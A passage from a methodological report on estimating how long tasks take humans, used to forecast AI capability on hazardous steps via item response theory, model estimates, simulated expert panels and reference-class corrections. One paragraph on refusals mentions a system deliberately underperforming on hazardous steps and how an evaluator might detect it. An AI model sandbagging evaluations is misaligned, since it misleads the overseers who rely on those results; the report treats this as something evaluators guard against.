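The second step uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing:

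$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big), \qquad \log h_i = \text{slope} \times b_i + \text{intercept}$$

Here:

- $p_{ij}$ is the probability that system $j$ succeeds at task $i$.
- $\theta_j$ is the system's ability and $b_i$ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the probability is one half.
- $a_i$ is the task's *discrimination*, which sets how sharply success rises with ability.
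- $h_i$ is the human duration.

This is close to METR's formula, with ability replacing the log of the horizon and difficulty replacing the log of the task's length. Fitting ability and difficulty together matters because mostly strong systems have attempted the newer benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues used raw success rates instead, the tasks looked too easy and the predicted times were too short.

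On METR's tasks, difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in log human time, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26. If a task of difficulty 0 took 20 minutes, a task of difficulty 2 would take about 1.7 hours and one of difficulty 4 about 8.7 hours.

### How accurate the inferred times are

The main test against recorded times used Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Liu and colleagues report that 92.3% of their predictions were between half and twice the first-solve time, though difficulty explained only 45% of the variation. They left out challenges that no system had solved, because the method can't estimate their difficulty. An assessor would therefore get no estimate for the steps that current systems always fail, which may include the longest ones.

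The close match is also slightly suspicious. The line converts difficulty into the time a typical METR baseliner would take, but a first-solve time is the fastest team's time and can be several times shorter than the median. The predictions may therefore be too short for a typical professional. The Cybench results came from nine AI models, and only one of them, GPT-4o, had also attempted METR's tasks, so the two sets are linked mostly through other benchmarks.

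Liu and colleagues also asked two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to estimate the times from the task descriptions. Both put the Cybench challenges in roughly the right order, but their estimates were well above the first-solve times. However, the prompt specified one experienced person working alone, so the longer estimates may have been correct.

On SWE-bench Verified, the inferred times matched the contractors' four time ranges better than the language models' answers did. But those ranges are estimates, so a method that matched them perfectly would also repeat the contractors' errors on short tasks.

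The method works best where longer tasks are clearly harder for AI systems. Fithian found that difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so it is a poor guide to a task's length in that range. The relationship is weaker still for ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers judged whether a manager would accept an AI response without edits. On the fitted curve, a fall in the acceptance rate from 60% to 55% corresponds to nearly six times as much human time, compared with only 23% more using the $\beta$ of 1 from the earlier examples. A small error in measuring success could therefore produce a large error in the inferred duration.

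The estimated time also depends on what counts as success. For GDPval, a set of assignments that professionals wrote to reflect their real work, the most common estimates were about 4 to 15 minutes, which seems short for professional work. Liu and colleagues used an AI model to grade these assignments and counted four points out of five as a pass. Lenient grading would make the tasks look easier and therefore quicker.

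### Asking a language model for the duration

Peters used an AI model to estimate many of the times in his hacking study. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran the largest test of such estimates against recorded times. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tickets, which are requests for changes or reports of faults, and compared the model's estimates with the time developers had logged.

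| Estimator | Rank correlation with logged time | Correlation of log times |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, after ten examples with times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic's description of Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers' is fair for ranking tasks. But the developers' estimates accounted for about 45% of the variation in log time and Claude's for only 21%, based on the squared log correlations. The developers had the advantage of knowing the code and having seen similar tickets. Claude overestimated short tickets and underestimated long ones. Sorting any imperfect estimates by actual time produces some of that pattern, but Claude's estimates also varied much less than the developers'.

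METR (2026) used GPT-5 to estimate how long its staff's AI-assisted coding would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of 34 human estimates, and most were longer. The log correlation of 0.83 is not directly comparable to the developers' 0.67, because GPT-5's estimates were compared only with other people's estimates, while the developers' were compared with logged time.

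Several evaluators have checked whether a model gives similar answers when they change the prompt or settings. Epoch AI, a research group, had a model estimate the human hours behind 20 merged code changes. Increasing the model's reasoning effort changed the median estimate by about 10%. Anthropic found correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between answers to differently worded versions of its question. Stable answers can still be inaccurate, since a model that always halved the true duration would be just as stable.

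*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mainly studthe question of whether AI agents can predict and control their own running time. A preliminary experiment with 4,100 sessions also varied whose time the models were asked to estimate. Fable 5's estimates for a skilled human professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were about three times as long. Replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed the answers by only about 3%.

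There was no gap for short tasks, but it grew to about tenfold for long ones. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report no comparison with people who had been timed, so an assessor can't use these ratios to correct a model's estimate. The ratios do show that how the question sheet describes the person affects estimates from models too.

### Simulating a panel of experts

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran a Delphi study with language models in every role. They gave five copies of a model different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and used another copy as the coordinator.

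For the calibration tests, Lorenz and Fritz hid one result from a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to predict it in a single round from the other results and descriptions of the AI agents. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the panels' predictions were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while predicting the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. None of the predicted quantities was a human duration.

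The models could have memorised some of these results, so Lorenz and Fritz also asked them for the Cybench success rates without giving any other data. The errors rose from under 5 points to 19 for GPT-5.1 and 13 for Opus 4.1, which suggests that memory alone can't explain the panels' accuracy. The simulated experts' plausible ranges were less reliable, containing the true value in 39% to 80% of cases across the three benchmarks and five models.

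Lorenz and Fritz then used simulated panels to repeat three studies that had used human experts. In SaferAI's malware pilot, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one human group by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. Nobody knows which group was right, so agreement with one of them is weak evidence of accuracy. In a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, the simulated panels' median estimate for 2050 under high warming was about half the human experts' median.

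SaferAI's larger ransomware study is the most useful comparison for estimating hours. The panels' probability estimates were close to the experts', but their estimates of counts were sometimes far from the experts'. The table gives the final medians for attackers with the most capable AI system.

| Quantity | Figure without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
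| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Durations resemble counts more than probabilities, so good results on probabilities don't show that a simulated panel can estimate hours.

The simulated experts also resembled one another more than real experts would. On the ransomware questions, personas with different backgrounds on the same model gave first answers 2.4 points apart, while personas with the same background on different models gave first answers 4.8 points apart. After the coordinator's summary, these gaps narrowed to 0.5 and 4.4 points. An assessor should therefore count five personas on one model as roughly one opinion, and use several models to see real disagreement.

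Most members of a simulated panel can make the same mistake, as happened with a question about ransom payments. The briefing said that 30% of victims paid and that those who paid gave an average of $550,000. Four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, although the human experts had answered about victims who paid. The one Opus persona that had started from the intended figure cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that it was an outlier. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona started close to $550,000. Simulated panels could help an assessor find ambiguous questions before she takes up the experts' time.

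### When success sets the task length

Inferring a step's duration from AI success is circular if the assessor then uses that duration to judge what AI systems can do. Suppose a system with a four-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 1 succeeds at a step 20% of the time. Using METR's formula, the assessor infers that the step takes a person 16 hours. Entering 16 hours back into the formula returns the 20% she started with.

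If an evaluator can run an AI system on a step, she doesn't need a human duration to learn how often the system succeeds. The duration would be most useful for steps she can't let an AI system attempt, but she has no results from those steps to infer it from.

This circular reasoning can also hide large errors. METR's time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, so a scale based on software could put a ten-minute visual computer task at 7 to 17 hours. That estimate would fit the system's record perfectly, and nothing in the calculation would show that people find the task easy.

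A similar problem arises when one model both estimates how long a task takes and judges whether an attempt succeeded. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had Claude do both using transcripts of its own use. For requests made through Anthropic's programming interface, Claude's estimated success rate was 50% on tasks that would take a human about 3.5 hours. If Claude gives longer estimates when a transcript shows a struggle, failures would cluster among the "long" tasks even if true length made no difference.

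Researchers can partly avoid the circularity by estimating task difficulty only from older AI systems' results. They can then test the inferred durations against a newer system's results, which weren't used to set them. This doesn't help with tasks that every older system failed, and older and newer systems may share weaknesses that people don't have.

Another safeguard is to hide the human times of some timed tasks, predict them, and calculate the overrun ratios. The hidden tasks should include the longest ones and some from a different field, since assessors usually want to extrapolate both to longer tasks and to other fields.

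Liu and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every six months, and present this as independent support for METR's trend. The support is only partly independent, because they estimate the newer systems' abilities from other benchmarks but still use METR's human times to convert ability into hours.

### Repeated guesses and refusals

A language model may repeat a duration that somebody has published. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that GPT-5 and GPT-4o typically overestimated their own running time by a factor of four to six, often predicting the minutes a human might take for work that took them seconds. The human durations a model has learned are a poor guide to a computer's speed. An assessor of hazardous tasks does want human durations, but many of those the model has learned will be guesses or come from people who succeeded unusually quickly.

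In *AgentTime*, the models sometimes named the person who had first done a task. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a well-known piece of programming software, Fable 5 estimated 240,000 minutes for a human and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated 250,000, or about two years of full-time work. Their estimates of their own time differed by a factor of two. The models may agree closely on the human figure because both drew on the same published history. If members of a human panel have also read that history, the models' agreement with them adds little evidence.

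Refusals make a task appear to take longer than it does if the evaluator counts them as failures. Suppose a system would succeed at a four-hour step half the time but refuses half of the attempts. Its measured success rate would drop to 25%, and the step would appear to take 12 hours. The evaluator should count refusals separately and leave them out of the fit. A system that deliberately performs below its ability would cause the same error without refusing, so she should be suspicious if it does much worse on a hazardous step than on harmless work of similar difficulty.

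A researcher who asks a model to estimate the hours can give it the same reduced question sheet that she gives to specialists. The model is then less likely to refuse, and the details of a hazardous plan stay out of an AI company's records.

### Using a model's estimate beside a human panel

The fairest way to decide how much weight to give an AI model is to ask it the same seed questions as the experts. The seeds must be unpublished or newer than the model's training data. The assessor can then score the AI with the classical model, counting it as one panel member even if she ran it with several personas. If the AI scores no better than a baseline that gives the same range for every seed, she should leave it out.

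AI models' estimates of human time are most likely to deserve some weight in software and computer intrusion, where evaluators can time people on similar tasks and AI systems can attempt them. Inferring a duration from AI systems' results also requires systems that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at the step, and the system under assessment should not be one of them.

AI models have less information about laboratory work. If much of the skill is tacit, the text they learn from contains little about the delays newcomers face, while a specialist may have seen those delays firsthand. For a clandestine project, the assessor has no timed results to show whether a model's estimate accounts for secrecy and poor feedback, so she should leave it out of the combined estimate. If the model's estimate is ten times the panel's, she can still compare the reasons given for both to check whether either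 estimate rests on a misreading of the question or omits part of the work.

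## Correcting an estimate and reporting its uncertainty

An assessor who knows how far her panel's estimates were off for harmless tasks can use those errors to correct its estimate for a hazardous step. She needs a *reference class*, a set of similar, completed tasks whose recorded durations help predict how long a new one will take. The idea comes from Kahneman and Tversky's outside view, which Bent Flyvbjerg later turned into a planning method. His *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) examines the method's first use in project management, on a tram line in Edinburgh.

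### Shifting and widening the estimate

Planners often allow for surprises by adding a fixed share to their estimate. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, an evidence paper for the UK government, notes that this share is often 10% and that planners choose it arbitrarily. With a reference class, the allowance comes from records:

1. Choose completed harmless tasks that resemble the step, before looking at how well the panel estimated them.
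2. Divide each task's timed duration by the panel's estimate to get its overrun ratio.
3. Multiply the panel's estimate for the step by the geometric mean of the ratios.
4. Use the spread of the ratios to set a range around the result.

In symbols, the corrected median and the two ends of the range are

$$T_{\text{median}} = E\,e^{\bar r}, \qquad T_{\text{low}},\,T_{\text{high}} = E\,\exp\!\Big(\bar r \mp t^{*} s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{n}}\Big)$$

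Here:

- $E$ is the panel's median for the step.
- $\bar r$ is the average of the natural logarithms of the ratios, so $e^{\bar r}$ is their geometric mean.
- $s$ is the standard deviation of those logarithms.
- $n$ is the number of tasks in the reference class.
- $t^{*}$ sets the width of the range. It comes from the t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which allows for the fact that a few ratios give only a rough idea of the spread.

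As an invented example, suppose the panel's median is 40 hours, and the same panel's estimates for five harmless tasks had overrun ratios of 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 4.0. Their geometric mean is 1.63, so the corrected median is about 65 hours. The logarithms of the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.60, and $t^{*}$ for a 90% range with 4 degrees of freedom is 2.13. Assuming that the ratios are log-normal, the range therefore extends a factor of 4.1 in each direction, from about 16 to 267 hours.

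For the AI system in the earlier examples, with a four-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 1, the correction lowers the predicted chance of success from 9% to 6%. The range matters more, since the predicted chance is 20% if the task takes 16 hours and 1.5% if it takes 267 hours.

If the assessor had treated the average of 1.63 and the spread of 0.60 as exactly right, she would have reported 24 to 176 hours, which is too narrow a range to base on five timed tasks. Even with twenty timed tasks whose ratios had the same average and spread, the range would still be 22 to 190 hours, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks.

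Some of the spread in these ratios comes from the timing rather than the panel. If three baseliners completed each task and varied as much as METR's did, differences between people would account for more than half of the variance. The range of 16 to 267 hours is therefore for what three people would record if someone could time them on the step, and the range for the underlying typical time is somewhat narrower.

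The assessor can compare her spread with METR's, which comes from a larger exercise. METR estimated how long tasks would take, then measured its errors on the tasks for which it later obtained successful timed attempts. The log standard deviation of those errors was 1.05, much larger than the 0.60 in the example, and using it would widen the corrected range to about 12 to 367 hours. If a panel seems much more accurate than METR's researchers, that may just be because its five tasks were easy to estimate.

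### How much depends on the choice of tasks

The table applies the same calculation to other reference classes. Only the ratios for the financial models, which took finance analysts an average of 18 hours to build, are real.

| Reference class | Factor | Corrected median (hours) | 90% range (hours) | AI system's predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five tasks above | 1.63 | 65 | 16–267 | 6% |
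| The same tasks without the one that overran fourfold | 1.30 | 52 | 19–144 | 7% |
| Five tasks with slow feedback (ratios 1.5, 2.5, 3, 4 and 8) | 3.25 | 130 | 31–550 | 3% |
| The five types of financial model | 1.31 | 52 | 17–161 | 7% |

Leaving out one awkward task lowers the top of the range by 123 hours. Machines break during hazardous work too, so a broken machine doesn't justify leaving a task out, though it may seem to. The assessor should therefore choose the tasks before she sees the ratios.

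A narrow class resembles the step more closely but contains fewer tasks. If only three of the five tasks were similar to the step, and their ratios had the same average and spread as the whole set, the 90% range would run from about 9 to 498 hours. A broad class gives a more stable correction factor, but that factor may be wrong for the step.

Most of the evidence that the method works comes from construction. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles in *Reference class forecasting*. In several studies, including ones on 420 building projects in Turkey and on social housing, reference classes gave more accurate cost forecasts than the usual methods. One study of Turkish projects found this advantage only in the early stages; other statistical forecasts were more accurate once the design was finished. A study of transport projects in Iceland found no clear reason to switch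 to reference classes, perhaps because the existing forecasts were already good. Similarly, an assessor whose panel did well on its seeds may gain little from a correction.

The review also covers a dispute over what causes the overruns being corrected for. Flyvbjerg attributes most of them to optimism and to planners who deliberately understate costs. Peter Love and colleagues argue that complexity and ordinary error explain them better, and that estimators can also be too pessimistic. The arithmetic is the same under either account, but the cause affects whether a correction factor can be justified for new tasks. Shared optimism would probably affect the estimate for a hazardous step too, whereas bad luck on five tasks would not.

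Correction factors from other fields are a poor substitute for the panel's own record. Even within construction, Cantarelli and colleagues cite average time overruns of 23% for transport projects, 45% for dams and 74% for hydroelectric plants, which would turn a 40-hour estimate into 49, 58 or 70 hours. *Planning for the planning fallacy* also objects to published corrections because they differ by country, field and type of project.

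Even a well-chosen reference class can leave an estimate too low. Edinburgh's planners had budgeted £320 million for the tram, including an allowance for overruns. Using the reference class, reviewers estimated a 50% chance that £357 million would be enough and an 80% chance that £400 million would be. The tram ended up costing about £628 million in the same prices. One such result doesn't refute a forecast that allowed a 20% chance of exceeding £400 million. The reviewers had warned that their figures were probably too low, because the project was at an earlier stage than those in the reference class.

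### Applying a correction only once

A correction is valid only for estimates made in the same way as the ones behind the ratios. If the experts on the panel see the five ratios, they may raise their own estimate from 40 to 65 hours. An assessor who then multiplies by 1.63 gets 106 hours, and the AI system's predicted chance drops below 4%. She should either correct the private estimates the experts gave before they saw the ratios or accept their revised estimates without correcting them further.

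It is easy to correct twice without noticing:

- The assessor adds a multiplier for slow feedback, as in the stand-in example, and then uses a reference class of tasks that overran because of slow feedback.
- She widens the experts' ranges because they were too narrow on the seeds, then widens the result again by the spread of the ratios. The ratios already include every way in which the panel's best guesses missed, so the range from the reference class should replace the panel's own range.
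- She uses the same seeds to set the experts' weights and to calculate the ratios. That makes the combined estimate look better than it would on a new task, so she should work out each seed's ratio using weights from the other seeds.

### What an error does to a date

Assessors often want to know when AI systems will reach a given task length. If horizons double every $D$ months, a system with a horizon of $h_0$ today has successors with a horizon of $L$ after $D\log_2(L/h_0)$ months. If the step is really $f$ times as long as the assessor thought, the date moves by

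$$\Delta = D \log_2 f$$

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a threefold error in a task's estimated length shifts by about 7.4 months the projected date when AI systems can complete it 80% of the time.

| Estimate of the doubling time | Shift for a factor of 3 (months) |
|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026: 4.7 months | 7.4 |
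| The same, leaving out any one AI system: 4.1 to 5.0 months | 6.5 to 7.9 |
| AISI, November 2025: 8 months | 12.7 |
| METR, newer suite, since 2023: 131 days | 6.8 |
| METR, original suite, since 2023: 165 days | 8.6 |
| METR, original suite, 2019 to 2025: 207 days | 10.8 |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) relies on the same reasoning when it says that measurements off by a factor of ten would change an arrival date by only about two years. With a doubling time of 207 days, the formula gives 1.9 years.

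In the example, correcting the step's estimate from 40 to 65 hours delays the date by 3.3 months, using AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. The ends of the range, 16 and 267 hours, give dates 19 months apart. These dates also assume that the doubling time stays the same, which is doubtful. Two later systems, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded AISI's trend, and in December AISI described a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. The 4.7-month figure is therefore only illustrative, and a current forecast would need a newer one.

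AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a company network, and later raised this to roughly 20, a change of less than a factor of 3. At 4.7 months per doubling, the difference corresponds to about 2.4 months. That calculation is no longer necessary for this network because AI systems have attempted the attack, and Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

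### When the error grows with task length

A constant factor moves every horizon by the same multiple and leaves the doubling time alone. If the factor depends on how long the task is, the trend itself changes. One simple way to describe such an error is

$$t_{\text{recorded}} = c\,t^{\gamma}, \qquad D_{\text{recorded}} = \frac{D}{\gamma}$$

where $t$ is the true duration, $c$ is a constant and $\gamma$ sets how the error changes with length. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the recorded durations are too spread out, so horizons seem to grow faster than they do.

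If evaluators judge the shortest tasks correctly and overestimate the longest threefold, the effect on the doubling time depends on how much the tasks differ in length. Over a ten-thousandfold range, roughly what METR's suite covers, $\gamma$ is 1.12 and the recorded doubling time is 11% too short. METR relies on this wide range to argue that such errors hardly affect the long-run trend. But recent systems differ mainly on tasks between about one and ten hours. If the error grows from none to threefold within that range, $\gamma$ is 1.48, and a published doubling time of 131 days would mean a real one of about 190.

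On the SWE-bench Verified repairs, for example, the contractors' time labels rise about 31-fold from the shortest group to the one-to-four-hour group, while the baseliners' times rise only fourfold, so $\gamma$ is about 2.5. Label error of that size would shorten the 143-day doubling time on METR's own tasks to about 58 days. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. The error is therefore large enough to account for the whole gap between 143 and 70 days, though this calculation rests on timings of six tasks.

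Changing the task suite can shift the trend as much as these errors do. METR estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days with its original suite and 131 days with the enlarged one, using mostly the same AI systems.

### Errors that cancel on average

Random errors in task lengths flatten the fitted curve even when they average out to zero. As a rough approximation, they multiply its slope by

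$$\frac{V}{V+W}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true log durations across the suite and $W$ is the variance of the errors. For a suite that spans a ten-thousandfold range, with errors as large as those in METR's estimates on every task, the slope keeps about 83% of its value. A system with a four-hour 50% horizon and a true $\beta$ of 1 would then seem to have an 80% horizon of 45 minutes instead of an hour. In a suite whose tasks all take between one and eight hours, the same errors would remove about four-fifths of the slope.

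*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* uses a simulation to check for this problem in its data on office work. The simulation starts from a slope of 1.08 and adds increasing random error to the durations behind 60,845 evaluations. The approximation above suggests that noise is unlikely to explain the study's nearly flat curve, because errors would have to make up about nine-tenths of the variance in the recorded log durations to reduce a slope near 1 to roughly 0.1.

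METR tried to remove the effect from its own horizons with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It added random errors to the task lengths, 200 times at each of several error levels, and recalculated the horizons. The longest horizons grew as the errors did, because overestimates collect among the longest tasks. METR then extended the pattern backwards to estimate the horizons with no error. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and the 80% horizon rose by 9%.

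These adjusted figures are very uncertain. Adding one more dose of error sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it. The size of the adjustment also depends on the statistical model. When METR gave every AI system the same slope, the adjustment reduced the 50% horizon by only 6%. Overall, METR judges that a correction might lower the leading systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

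AI results alone can't show how large the errors in human time are. A flat curve may mean that the durations are noisy, or that tasks of the same true length differ widely in how hard they are for AI systems. Evaluators have to time people to tell which is true, but according to Fithian, 29% of METR's 228 tasks rely on an expert's estimate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) used METR's data to test whether a system's risk of failure grows as it works through a task, and with the enlarged suite, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

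An error also matters less where Fithian's curve is nearly flat. Recording a 15-minute task as 5 minutes has little effect on the prediction, but recording a 15-hour task as 5 hours has a much larger one.

### Which mistake is the dangerous one

Whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate a duration depends on which duration it is and what the assessor is using it for. In the table, the true horizon is four hours, the true length of the step is 16 hours, and $\beta$ is 1.

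| Which durations are half their true length | Horizon used (hours) | Step length used (hours) | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| The hazardous step | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| The benchmark tasks | 2 | 16 | 11% |
| Both | 2 | 8 | 20% |

If the estimate for the hazardous step is too short, the AI system seems closer to being able to complete the step than it is. A developer may then restrict a harmless system, but the error is unlikely to hide a danger. If the benchmark durations are too short, the system's horizon also looks shorter than it is, and the assessor may miss a real risk. The evidence that estimates are more often too short than too long is therefore reassuring only if it applies to the step and not to the benchmark.

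A bias that affects the panel's estimates and the benchmark's equally cancels out, as the last row shows. For computer intrusion, the assessor can check whether the biases match by asking her panel to estimate some of the benchmark tasks without seeing the recorded times. If the panel underestimates those tasks by the same factor as the benchmark's estimators did, the two errors will roughly cancel. This check would not work for laboratory tasks, because a laboratory specialist's guesses about software tasks would be uninformative.

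Whether it is more dangerous to estimate too short or too long a time for a step can also depend on how the estimate is used. Suppose a person with AI help finishes the step in 10 hours, and the true time without AI is 60. If the panel estimates 20 hours without AI, the help appears to save 10 hours when it really saves 50, so the short estimate makes AI look less dangerous than it is. But for a network defender deciding how often to check for intruders, an estimate that is too long could be disastrous.

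For these reasons, the experts should give their best guesses, and the assessor should add any safety margin at the end, where readers can see it. Builders do something similar. According to *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, planners choose the size of the correction from the distribution of past overruns and the risk of an overrun they will accept. In the example, a builder who accepts a 20% risk would plan for 121 hours. An assessor worried that an AI system can already manage the step would look at the low end of the same distribution. There is a 20% chance that the step takes less than 35 hours, and if it does, the system has at least a 10% chance of success.

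### A reporting sheet

Readers need to know what kind of evidence an estimate rests on, and a letter grade is a compact way to tell them:

- A: an evaluator timed people on the task itself.
- B: an evaluator timed people on a stand-in task, and someone adjusted the result.
- C: a panel estimated the duration, and the organisers scored it on seed questions.
- D: experts estimated the duration without seeds.
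- E: one person guessed, or an AI model supplied the figure.

Estimates for most hazardous steps cannot earn grade A. If an estimate combines several kinds of evidence, such as a timed stand-in and a guess about secrecy, the assessor should grade each part separately. A completed sheet for the 40-hour example might look like this, again with invented details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Working hours by which half of 100 professionals would finish, if all kept trying; five years' experience, new to the step, no AI tools, mistakes included |
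| Waiting time | About four days, not included in the hours |
| Source grade | C |
| Seeds | Ten harmless tasks of 3 to 90 hours; the panel's 90% ranges contained seven of the timed durations |
| Estimate before correction | 40 hours, from six experts with equal weights |
| Correction | Multiplied by 1.63, from the five seeds most like the step, chosen before anyone saw the timings; no other correction for bias |
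| Corrected estimate and range | 65 hours; 90% range 16 to 267 hours |
| Dissent | One expert's estimate was 12 hours (20 after correction), because she expects most people to recognise a familiar technique |
| Effect on the conclusion | A 6% chance for an AI system with a four-hour horizon; 1.5% to 20% across the range, and 17% on the dissenting estimate |

The sheet should include the estimate before correction, so that another assessor can later apply a better reference class without correcting twice. It should also include the dissent, because a single median doesn't show it and in this case it nearly triples the AI system's chance.

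Some faults are visible from the sheet alone:

- The duration is a single number, with no description of the person or of when the clock starts and stops.
- The top of the 90% range is only two or three times the bottom. With errors as large as those METR measured, it would be about 30 times the bottom.
- The correction is a round figure, such as 10% or a doubling, with no list of the tasks behind it.
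- Every task in the reference class is a well-known project that ran late.
- All the steps have the same correction, although some are routine and others often fail.
- The experts disagreed widely in private and agreed closely after the discussion, and nobody recorded why.
- The range is wide, but the conclusion uses only the median.
- Someone changed the estimate after seeing how an AI system performed, without any new evidence about people.
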